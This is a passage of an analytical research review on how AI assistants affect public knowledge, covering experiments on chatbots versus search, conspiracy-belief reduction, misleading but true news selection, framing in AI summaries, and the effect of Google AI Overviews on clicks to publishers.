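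They then asked 1,147 people how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant researched two of the four topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, then rated all the statements again. The two topics that each participant had not researched served as a comparison.

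On a seven-point scale, people agreed with true statements about one point more than with false ones. Researching a topic with a chatbot or a search engine widened that gap by roughly 0.4 of a point. In the units of the statistical model, research added 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The best estimate is that people learn equally well with either tool, but chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

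Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two US experiments with nationally representative samples, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Both teams used chatbots as a substitute for search and measured what users learned, but not how the substitution affected the websites those users would otherwise have visited.

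Larger changes have come from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the common view that facts can't change the minds of people who want to believe. More than 3,000 people took part, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. Each wrote down a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot then answered that evidence. Their belief fell, and the drop lasted at least two months, according to Gaskell, a blogger who summarised the research. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", as long as it addresses what people actually believe.

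The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues repeated the exercise with people who were merely unsure. Belief fell by 12.1 points from an average of about 55, so people gave up more than a fifth of their belief, and 16% of them moved by 40 points or more. The persuasion doesn't seem to depend on people giving machines special authority. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the effect held whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to an AI.

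Luettgau and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,711 people in which they told GPT-4o, for some participants, to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to beliefs, although Costello and colleagues had changed beliefs substantially with a similar instruction. A likely reason is that Luettgau's participants were researching a topic and could ask what they liked, whereas Costello's had to debate one claim with a model instructed to persuade them.

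### Who gains, and from what kind of use

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), the developers of a voting-advice chatbot asked users whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape. The typical answer was 5 out of 7, but people who used chatbots every day had about 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain as people who rarely or never used them. These gains are self-reported, and people who like chatbots may overrate what they learned from one. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which examined changes in political knowledge and confidence, similarly states in its subtitle that engagement and efficacy (a person's sense of being able to understand politics) matter more than explanations. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*,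 warn that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. If people who are already confident gain the most, average knowledge could rise while a growing share of the public falls behind.

Participants also shape the treatment they receive. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes researchers assigning a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same type of chatbot conversation. The two will type different things and get different replies. Random assignment can therefore measure the effect of being offered the conversation, but not, by itself, the effect of what the chatbot said.

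Outside the laboratory, people mostly ask AI about other things. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that looking for information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of what users type in political conversations with AI, and much of it concerns dealings with public institutions. Someone who wants help with a tax form may not learn, or want to learn, anything about tax policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people researching an issue than about typical use.

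### Earlier alarms about new media

One argument for expecting society to adapt is historical. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) place the fear of AI-made falsehoods in a long line of moral panics about new technology. They think these panics rest on the mistaken belief that other people are gullible. They note that photographs and film could be forged too, and that the news professions developed ways to deal with this.

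They respond to three specific fears. AI can produce more misinformation, but falsehoods were already abundant and easy to produce, and most people consume very little of them. Consumption is limited by demand, which comes mainly from a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions. AI can make falsehoods more convincing, but it can also help reporters do better work. AI could also tailor falsehoods to each reader, but the cost of reaching people would remain, and tailored political messages have had small effects in most studies.

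Their argument about quality rests on how little misinformation people read. They estimate that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news for the added misinformation to outweigh the added news. Suppose that 99 of every 100 articles people read are reliable. If AI led them to read 1% more reliable news, that would add about one article, and they would have to read twice as much misinformation to match it.

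The same figures are less reassuring about the loss of reliable news. If the person reads 5% fewer reliable articles, they lose about five, which is five times all the misinformation they saw. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about false content and set aside the effects of ordinary chatbot answers, so this isn't a fair criticism of them. But anyone who uses their conclusion to dismiss the argument about accurate answers is applying it to a different problem. They argue that extra falsehoods will mostly go unseen because attention is finite. But the same limit also means that time spent with an assistant replaces time spent on something else.

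In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay repeat that current concerns go beyond the evidence. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written before the 2024 US election, describes a similar split between people who foresaw a flood of misinformation and people who expected an increase with little effect. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain the risk of the sceptics' caution through an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The history of false alarms is a good reason to discount predictions of disaster but a weaker reason to postpone measurement, because a slow decline in reporting would look much like a false alarm for years.

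### When fakes make a newspaper more valuable

The best experimental evidence that readers adapt comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily where one of the researchers works. The researchers recruited the readers in February and March 2025. About half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones, and got only 28% of the answers right. The rest had to name the countries that pictures came from, and got 88% right.

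The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary between people. It also lowered trust in news outlets, including the newspaper itself, and in social media platforms by about 0.05 standard deviations. (In an earlier abstract, Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1.) Another experiment, *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), also found that people believed news less after receiving information about generative AI.

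But the worried readers used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose behaviour the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits over the next three days. Five months later they were about a third less likely to have cancelled a subscription. Few readers cancelled in either group, so the share who stayed differed by just over one percentage point.

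Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which readers want accurate reports. Each outlet has an error level, σ, which measures how widely its reports scatter around the truth. AI fakes can raise an outlet's error level by Δ, but a trustworthy outlet can check its material and limit the increase to α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1. For example, if a newspaper starts with an error level of 1 and a social media feed with 2, and Δ is 2 and α is a quarter, the newspaper's error level rises to 1.5 and the feed's to 4. Readers have reason to trust the newspaper less, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 1 to 2.5.

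The experiment's results apply mostly to loyal readers. About 94% of the participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. A follow-up survey a year later, with a different sample, no longer found an effect on concern. A quiz can apparently help a good newspaper keep its committed customers, but there is little evidence that it brings in new ones.

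The model's result also depends on other sources making errors. If an accurate assistant with an error level of 1.7 replaced the feed in the example, the newspaper's advantage would shrink from 2.5 to 0.2, and by the same logic demand for the newspaper would fall. Fakes send readers back to sources they trust, much like the chatbot errors that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call a natural brake. The finding is therefore encouraging about a world full of AI fakes, but it provides almost no evidence about one full of accurate AI answers.

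### Do individual gains add up?

The benefits of individual accurate answers sometimes add up across society. The evidence that people landed on the moon doesn't go out of date or need new reporting to renew it, so a chatbot can talk a million people out of a false belief about the landing without using anything up. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, debunking one conspiracy theory also weakened belief in others that the conversation had not touched. Each person who is persuaded may go on to argue with relatives, so the total benefit could exceed the sum of the individual ones.

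Current affairs are different because new facts must constantly be reported. Every experiment on learning described here compared people at a single point in time, when chatbot users and search users drew on the same supply of reporting, so none could detect a loss that both groups shared. If AI answers cost newspapers so much income that half the facts about local government went unreported ten years from now, a researcher who repeated the British experiment might find that both groups learned half as much as before, but the difference between them would still be about zero.

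The British experiment also tested everyone on the same statements, so it could not show whether participants came away with varied knowledge or had all learned the same few things, like the residents who all got one answer about the council budget.

If chatbots and search teach equally well, the measured benefit of switching to chatbots is the two minutes people save. That time is valuable across millions of users, but even a modest loss of reporting could outweigh it. Newer chatbots that search the web may teach more than the ones Luettgau and colleagues tested, which would raise the benefit. The search engines they now compete with often show AI summaries too.

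### What past adaptation depended on

Simon, Altay and Mercier credit the rarity of misinformation in wealthy democracies to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and to norms that these professions built up over time. They do not claim that societies adapt by themselves, and they warn that AI might do more harm in countries with weaker media. Much of the money to pay these professionals has come from readers and from advertisers who wanted to reach them.

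Past experience with photography and film is good evidence that institutions learn to cope with forgeries, but weaker evidence about AI, which does part of the newspaper's job for the reader. Photography and film gave newspapers new kinds of material to verify, but neither could summarise the morning's paper for people who hadn't bought it.

The adaptation that Campante and colleagues measured also depends on income from readers. They estimate that the subscribers who stayed were worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, plus 3.3 million visits that it could sell to advertisers. If AI answers diverted those readers, they would reduce the revenue that rewards an outlet for being trustworthy. But not all reporting depends on revenue from readers. Germany's public broadcasters are funded mainly by a household levy, and the participants trusted them almost as much as the newspaper.

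Markets may also be slow to reward accurate AI. Evans and colleagues expect companies to supply too little truthfulness, because much of the benefit is greater trust across society and because customers can't detect every falsehood. This is also an argument about externalities, though it concerns false statements rather than the decline of sources. Findings from Costello and colleagues support the concern. Their participants rated the conspiracy-promoting model's arguments more highly than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the conspiracy-promoting model. If customers can prefer the less truthful product, competition will not reliably produce answers that meet the accuracy standard.

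### Where the positions part

The dispute turns on five questions:

1. Can a selection of true statements leave the public misinformed, or do follow-up questions and other sources correct it?
2. Do people who receive an AI answer stop visiting the sources behind it, or do they mostly skip visits they would not have made anyway?
3. When publishers lose readers, does society lose reporting and shared knowledge, or do subscriptions, public funding and payments from AI companies make up the difference?
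4. Do assistants take attention away from public matters and make people's views more alike, or do they save time and show people more than they would otherwise have seen?
5. If there is harm, should developers change how their systems answer, or should publishers, regulators and other institutions change the conditions around them?

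## Whether true statements can leave the public misinformed

True reports can mislead people about how common something is. Suppose five million people take a medicine that harms one in every 100,000 of them, or 50 people. Newspapers run a story about each of those 50 and about 100 of the patients who came to no harm. All 150 stories are true, but a reader who took them as a fair sample would think the medicine harms one patient in three.

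The size of the distortion depends on how often newspapers report each kind of case:

odds of harm in the news = true odds × (share of harmful cases reported ÷ share of harmless cases reported).

In the example, the true odds are about 1 to 100,000, but the share reported is 50,000 times higher for the rarer case, so the odds in the news are 1 to 2. Few readers take those odds literally, since most know that newspapers prefer the unusual. But to correct the distortion, a reader would have to know roughly how large the factor is, and newspapers don't publish it. Reading more stories doesn't help if they arrive in the same proportions.

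### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the harm from this kind of news in a 2024 *Science* study. They asked which Facebook links did most to discourage Americans from getting the COVID-19 vaccine between January and March 2021, early in the rollout. They reasoned that a link does widespread harm only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they estimated persuasiveness and reach separately (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024).

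To estimate persuasiveness, the researchers showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 vaccine stories, some of them known misinformation, and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The rating that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. According to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts*, a news report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, this held regardless of any effect of the headline's truthfulness. The researchers then used ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links, and weighted each prediction by the number of views Facebook had recorded.

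For the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, the multiplication is easy to approximate. False claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points when people saw them. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million US users:

1.5 × 8.7/233 ≈ 0.06 points per user.

The researchers' figure for flagged links, built up link by link, was 0.05 points. For unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, it was 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. Since a flagged link did more damage per view, the unflagged ones must have had more than 46 times as many views, which puts them at over 400 million. One *Chicago Tribune* article had 54.9 million. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that a federal agency was investigating. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw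 the link probably never read that far. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, which found that people had shared 75% of news links without opening them.

The 2.28-point figure is a prediction about vaccination intentions that nobody checked against vaccination records. Allen and her colleagues made an exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. That is well below the 5.3 million people who make up 2.28% of users, presumably because some people who intend to get vaccinated don't. The calculation also extrapolates from 130 headlines to 13,206 links and adds up the effects of single views, although a person's tenth alarming headline may affect them less than the first.

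Fact-checkers examine only some of what circulates, so the unflagged links may include falsehoods that nobody had checked. MIT Sloan reports that low-credibility websites received 5.1% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or about 140 million. Even if all of those views had gone to unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, such links from other outlets would still have received more than 260 million views. The 46-fold difference is therefore only a rough comparison of true stories with false ones, but the study is still good evidence that stories no fact-checker would mark as false can do more harm in total than the ones fact-checkers flag.

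Allen gave a political example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Readers can also do the selecting. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, identified articles from reliable outlets that were shared on Twitter by users who also shared fake news. Storylines from misinformation were more common in these articles than in others from the same outlets. This fits the idea that people collect true reports to support a misleading story, though the outlets may have had no such purpose.

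### Misleading people with genuine research

In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasizing research that favored the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether a campaign like this could work on an audience that reasons perfectly about the evidence it receives.

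Scientists in the model compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist tests whichever treatment they currently favor, shares the results with colleagues, and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of B and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who shares only the genuine results that happen to favor A.

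With small studies, the propagandist has plenty of material. Suppose that B works 55% of the time and that each of 20 scientists tries it on ten patients. By chance, about a quarter of these studies (26%) will have fewer than five successes and seem to favor A. If B could only have a success rate of 55% or 45%, each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The 200 patients will typically include 20 more successes than failures, so anyone who saw all the studies would have evidence of

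1.22^20 ≈ 55 to 1

in favor of B. The five or so unlucky studies will have about 16 more failures than successes between them. Somebody who saw only those would have evidence of about 25 to 1 against B. Every number they received would be correct, and so would every step of their reasoning.

By the same arithmetic, a policy maker who heard from the propagandist and directly from ten of the scientists would typically receive ten extra successes from the scientists and 16 extra failures from the propagandist, and would still drift towards the wrong conclusion. Hearing from all 20 scientists would just about outweigh the propaganda. In the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists often became almost certain that B was better while policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

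Larger studies protect the policy makers best. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in 1,000 would favor A by chance, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. A bigger difference between the treatments also helps. Adding more scientists often doesn't help, because policy makers have time for only a few of them, while the propagandist can search through all the results.

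The policy makers in the model never ask why all the news from one source is bad. If they knew that there had been 20 studies and that the source passed on every unfavorable result, they could work out the truth by counting. If B were the worse treatment, about ten of the 20 studies would have gone against it, so only five unfavorable results would be evidence in B's favor. Selected evidence misleads people who don't know that it was selected, or don't know how much evidence it was selected from.

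Selection can mislead even without malice. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who shared one result for each side in every round, in the spirit of a rule that from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to give controversial topics balanced coverage. The policy makers were slower to accept the better treatment. An AI assistant that answered a largely settled question by citing one study for each side would have the same effect, even if it described both studies accurately.

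### What partisan television leaves out

Experiments on what people learn from months of selected news are hard to run because people choose their own news. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got around this by paying people to change channels, in a study later published as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. According to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, and paid about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead for four weeks in September 2020. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and had to pass quizzes on what they had seen.

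That month CNN concentrated on the pandemic and voting by mail, while Fox concentrated on racial protests. Both channels played down news awkward for their own side, a practice the researchers call partisan coverage filtering. They told Picot in a *Priority Theme Spotlight* interview that Fox was far less likely to cover Trump's failures over COVID-19, and CNN far less likely to cover his success in getting Israel to establish normal relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

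The paid viewers learned some of what Fox had left out. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they were 6 points more likely than the comparison group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They remained conservative, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted. Their trust in CNN didn't rise, but they became more likely to agree that Fox would not discuss it if Trump did something bad. This suggests that people can discover an omission when they have another source to compare, even one they dislike.

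The paid viewers also changed their minds about which issues mattered, and were far less likely to say that the issues Fox emphasised were important. Researchers call the media's influence on what people consider important agenda-setting. The term comes from a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who had interviewed undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They found that the issues these voters considered important closely matched those the news covered most. That match doesn't show whether the news influenced the voters or reflected their concerns. Broockman and Kalla chose at random who would be paid, so their result is stronger evidence of influence. No fact-check could have produced or prevented the change in the viewers' priorities, because a ranking of issues is neither true nor false.

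The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Some of the beliefs that weakened were false, such as the belief that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots. Changing channels also changed the presenters, the tone and the arguments along with the choice of facts. Other sources can correct a one-sided selection, but the improvement here didn't last. Lempinen reports that two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

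### Corrections that weaken belief in true news

Fact-checks and warnings about misinformation can mislead even when everything in them is accurate. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts with a fact-check, tips on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. A control group rated the same claims.

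Most of the posts made people less likely to believe the false claims, but many also made them less likely to believe the true ones. In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim reduced belief in false claims by 0.35 on the researchers' scale and belief in true claims by 0.11. These fact-checks would do more good than harm if people met as many false claims as true ones. But if 99 of every 100 claims are true, as in the earlier example about news articles, the total loss of belief in true claims is about 30 times the loss of belief in false ones. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument but don't do this calculation.

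The researchers also tested tips for spotting biased news, which they expected to help people notice selective reporting without making them doubt everything. The tips raised scepticism towards true claims in both the United States and Poland, and in the United States they didn't reduce belief in false ones. (The paper's discussion says the tips had no effect, which doesn't match its estimates.) General warnings about bias don't seem to be enough, and people probably need to know what a particular report left out.

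These side effects were small and short-lived. In Hong Kong none of the effects was statistically significant, and in the United States they had all disappeared within a week. American fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones, despite the extra scepticism. The results are therefore a reason to design corrections carefully rather than to stop making them.

### From feeds to answers

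None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, which differs from a feed or a television channel. Facebook ranks posts partly by how likely people are to react to them, and the 54.9 million views of the doctor's story came mostly from people who hadn't gone looking for it. People who use an assistant do some of the selecting themselves through the questions they ask. Someone who asks for cases of people who died soon after a vaccination will probably get a list of true cases, while someone who asks how often the vaccine kills people should get a rate. An assistant's answer can also include the context that a headline omits.

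But the Facebook study's method of multiplying effect by exposure applies to assistants as well. If a slightly lopsided answer moved each reader by half a percentage point, an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups would almost certainly miss it, because its margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about four points. Among 100 million readers, half a point is 500,000 people. Small experiments that find no harm from an assistant's choice of facts can't rule out harm on this scale.

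The most direct evidence about AI comes from research on summaries. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 AI systems. Most of the summaries were one sentence long. They call a summary framed if it presents the story through a recognisable interpretation, which can come from selective emphasis, an omission or a loaded word. In one example, a human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. An AI system's summary of the same article was also compatible with the facts, but it described a growing scandal.

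Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries to check the votes. The expert agreed with 78% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16% of the summaries that the models had labelled unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals, and estimated that people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both figures. Models trained further on this kind of summary framed less than their original versions did, so further training can reduce framing.

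These figures have limitations. The correction uses the same two percentages for every system, so if the voting models were more likely to see framing in polished AI prose, measurement error would explain part of the gap between large models and people. Most of the systems are also several generations old. The one-sentence limit forces any writer to leave out nearly everything, while an assistant writing several paragraphs can include more. Framing also doesn't always mislead, since if it did, more than half of the human summaries of politics would be misleading too.

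Less framing may not always be better, and a developer who tried to remove all of it would still be choosing what to emphasize. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that an AI summary may drop the moral perspective a journalist deliberately gave a story. In its experiments, keeping an article's morally loaded words preserved more of that perspective without making the summary worse. If an article exposes the neglect of patients in a care home, a summary in the most neutral language possible might leave out what the reporter most wanted readers to know.

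AI also writes some of the headlines in feeds. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) tests language models on headlines because newsrooms already use the models to write them and people often read a headline without the article. An AI system could therefore write the next headline like the one about the doctor, and someone could ask another system to explain it.

### Supplying the missing base rate

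Defenders of the accuracy standard have a good reply to much of this. An assistant can supply the base rate, meaning how often something happens in general, which is exactly what the misleading headlines left out. Suppose that ten million adults get a vaccine and that 1% of adults die each year from all causes. Even if the vaccine is harmless,

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 14/365 ≈ 3,800

of them will die within two weeks of the injection. These are round numbers for illustration, but anyone who has seen a calculation like this will find one doctor's death much less informative. Similarly, an assistant could tell somebody worried about the discarded ballots that there were nine of them. Journalists could add such figures too, but an assistant can do so at the moment when a person is wondering about the story, and can answer the next question as well.

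The experiments by Costello and colleagues support this reply. Their chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs by responding to the evidence each person had given, which is more like explaining a particular omission than giving the general warnings that Hoes and colleagues tested. When asked how often a well-documented event happens, a good assistant seems more likely to correct the distortion in the news than to add to it.

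The reply is weaker where there is no base rate to supply. An assistant summarizing a council budget has no comparable figure for deciding whether to mention the library's hours or the loan for the sports hall, and McCombs and Shaw's voters would have had no statistic to consult on whether one issue deserved more attention than another. Even where a rate exists, an assistant asked only whether the story about the doctor was true may accurately answer "yes" without mentioning the rate.

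Researchers could fairly easily measure how often assistants provide the missing figure unprompted. They could show people a true but alarming headline, let half of them ask an assistant about it in their own words, and then ask everyone how often they think such events happen.

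## Whether AI answers draw readers away from their sources

An AI assistant can supply a missing base rate only if somebody has published it, and many publishers depend on readers' visits for income. Someone who reads an AI answer and closes the page might otherwise have visited a publisher's site, or might not have visited any site. Traffic records can't separate these cases because they contain only the visits that took place. To tell whether AI answers reduce visits, researchers have to find out what similar people do when no AI answer appears.

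### Hiding AI Overviews from some users

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran the study in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* without Google's help. They wrote an extension for the Chrome browser that recorded people's searches and clicks and could change the results page before anyone saw it. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing to exclude people who used their computers mostly to fill in surveys. This left 1,065 desktop users, whom the researchers observed for two weeks each in January and February 2026.

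Each person got one of three versions of Google at random. A control group of 396 people saw the normal results page. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Searches by the remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search. In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure, so they were unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers.

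Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension recorded these searches even when it hid the Overview, so the researchers could compare searches with a hidden Overview to searches with a visible one.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
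| **All other searches** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced outside clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to other websites, by 38% and made zero-click searches a third more common. The other searches served as a placebo test because the extension changed nothing on those pages. If the group without Overviews had already been more inclined to click, it would have clicked more on those searches too, but the difference between the groups there was small enough to be chance.

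Out of every 100 searches with an Overview, 72 ended without a visit to another website, but 54 would have ended that way anyway. In the other 18, the person would have opened a website if the Overview hadn't appeared. Counting all 72 zero-click searches as lost visits therefore exaggerates the loss fourfold.

This is still a working paper, and its estimates have changed slightly. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) summarises the June revision, which reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. Before collecting the data, the researchers listed the outcomes they would measure in a public registry, under the title *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, but an effect this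 large shows up clearly with fewer.

### The effect over all searches

The 38% applies only to searches that trigger an Overview. Averaged over all searches, the loss is

0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10 clicks per search.

People without Overviews made about 0.64 outside clicks per search overall, so this is a loss of roughly 15%. Comparing all searches directly gives a loss of 19%, from 0.64 clicks without Overviews to 0.52 with them, because that comparison also includes the small difference on the placebo searches. Counting by person gives a loss of 13%, since people in the control group made about 51 outside clicks on average over two weeks, and hiding Overviews added 7.6 on the affected searches. Overviews thus seem to have reduced these users' clicks from Google to other websites by between an eighth and a fifth.

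In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, lost visits correspond to a rise in λ, the share of search time that bypasses producers. If all reading began with a Google search and time spent were proportional to clicks, losing 15% of visits would raise λ from 0.2 to 0.32. The actual rise would be much smaller because readers also reach publishers in many other ways.

### Which clicks disappeared

More than 80% of the Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and almost the whole effect came from these. Hiding them raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the Overview would have appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference (0.68 clicks against 0.69). Prominence may well explain the difference, but Google chooses the position, and it may place Overviews lower on searches where people were going to click a link anyway. Only an experiment that moved the same Overview up and down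 the page could separate these explanations. The site that Google ranked first lost the most clicks, receiving 0.12 per search with an Overview above it and 0.23 without one.

The trade publication PPC Land reports that the revised paper also sorts searches by purpose. About 71% were informational, meaning that people wanted to find something out, and hiding Overviews added 0.26 clicks per affected informational search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular website or buy something, though they had fewer of those searches to study. The loss therefore falls on visits made to learn something, the kind that matters for source erosion. But informational searches include recipes and film casts as well as council budgets, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the missing visits would have gone to news sites.

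Overviews link to their sources, and these links could in principle make up for some of the loss. In a ProMarket essay on their findings, Agarwal and Sen report that the links supplied only about 8% of clicks.

The experiment also weakly tests whether distrust of AI sends people to the sources. If it does, Overviews should reduce clicks to sources more among people who trust AI. Hiding Overviews raised clicks by 0.27 per search among people with high trust in AI-generated information and by 0.19 among the rest, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger, and less likely to be due to chance, between people who were comfortable using AI tools (0.28) and people who were less comfortable (0.15). This fits the idea, but comfort may also reflect how good people are at getting what they need from a summary. The experiment did not vary the accuracy of the Overviews.

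### What users gained

At the end of the study, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The averages were around 4 out of 5 whether or not people had seen Overviews. The lost visits are therefore close to a textbook externality, because they hurt the sites without making searchers noticeably less satisfied.

The survey could have missed a real benefit, though. In the podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people might enjoy a small convenience at the time and forget it by the end of two weeks. The questions were also about opinions rather than knowledge, so someone who read an accurate Overview could have learned more or less than someone who opened the top link and still have given Google the same rating.

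People in AI Mode were much less satisfied, with an average overall rating of about 2.9, and made only 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. This comparison is less reliable because many of them uninstalled the extension or found another one that switched AI Mode off. Those who stayed may have been the people who least wanted to visit other websites, which would exaggerate the fall in clicks. But the researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which raises the number of clicks per search. They call the result exploratory. The low ratings don't prove that people dislike AI Mode when they choose it, since the extension sent participants there even when they only wanted their bank's login page.

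### Browsing records from before the experiment

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had already found a similar pattern by observing people's browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which Pew first reported that July. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in just 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an Overview (26% against 16%).

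Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The complaint has some merit, because Overviews appear more often on long queries and questions, and people who type a question may be less likely to click anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for query length and form and for each person's habits, and the difference remained, but they make no claim about cause. They also had to reload the results pages in April to see which searches produced an Overview, so they will have misclassified some searches. The reloaded pages may also have contained different links, which would hide some real clicks and may partly explain why Pew's click rates are so far below those in the experiment.

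Random assignment removes the main objection, because the two groups made the same kinds of searches and clicks still fell by well over a third when Overviews appeared. The Pew study remains useful because, unlike Prolific's users, its participants came from a panel built to represent the country.

### Publishers' falling traffic

Chartbeat, which sells traffic analysis to publishers, has the longest data series on how publishers' traffic has changed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* reports that traffic from Google Search to sites in Chartbeat's network fell by 21.9% in the year to July 2025 and by 40.2% in the year to July 2026. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives a fall of 34% for the year to December 2025. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*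 describes a Reuters Institute survey in which 280 media executives forecast, on average, a further fall of 43% within three years.

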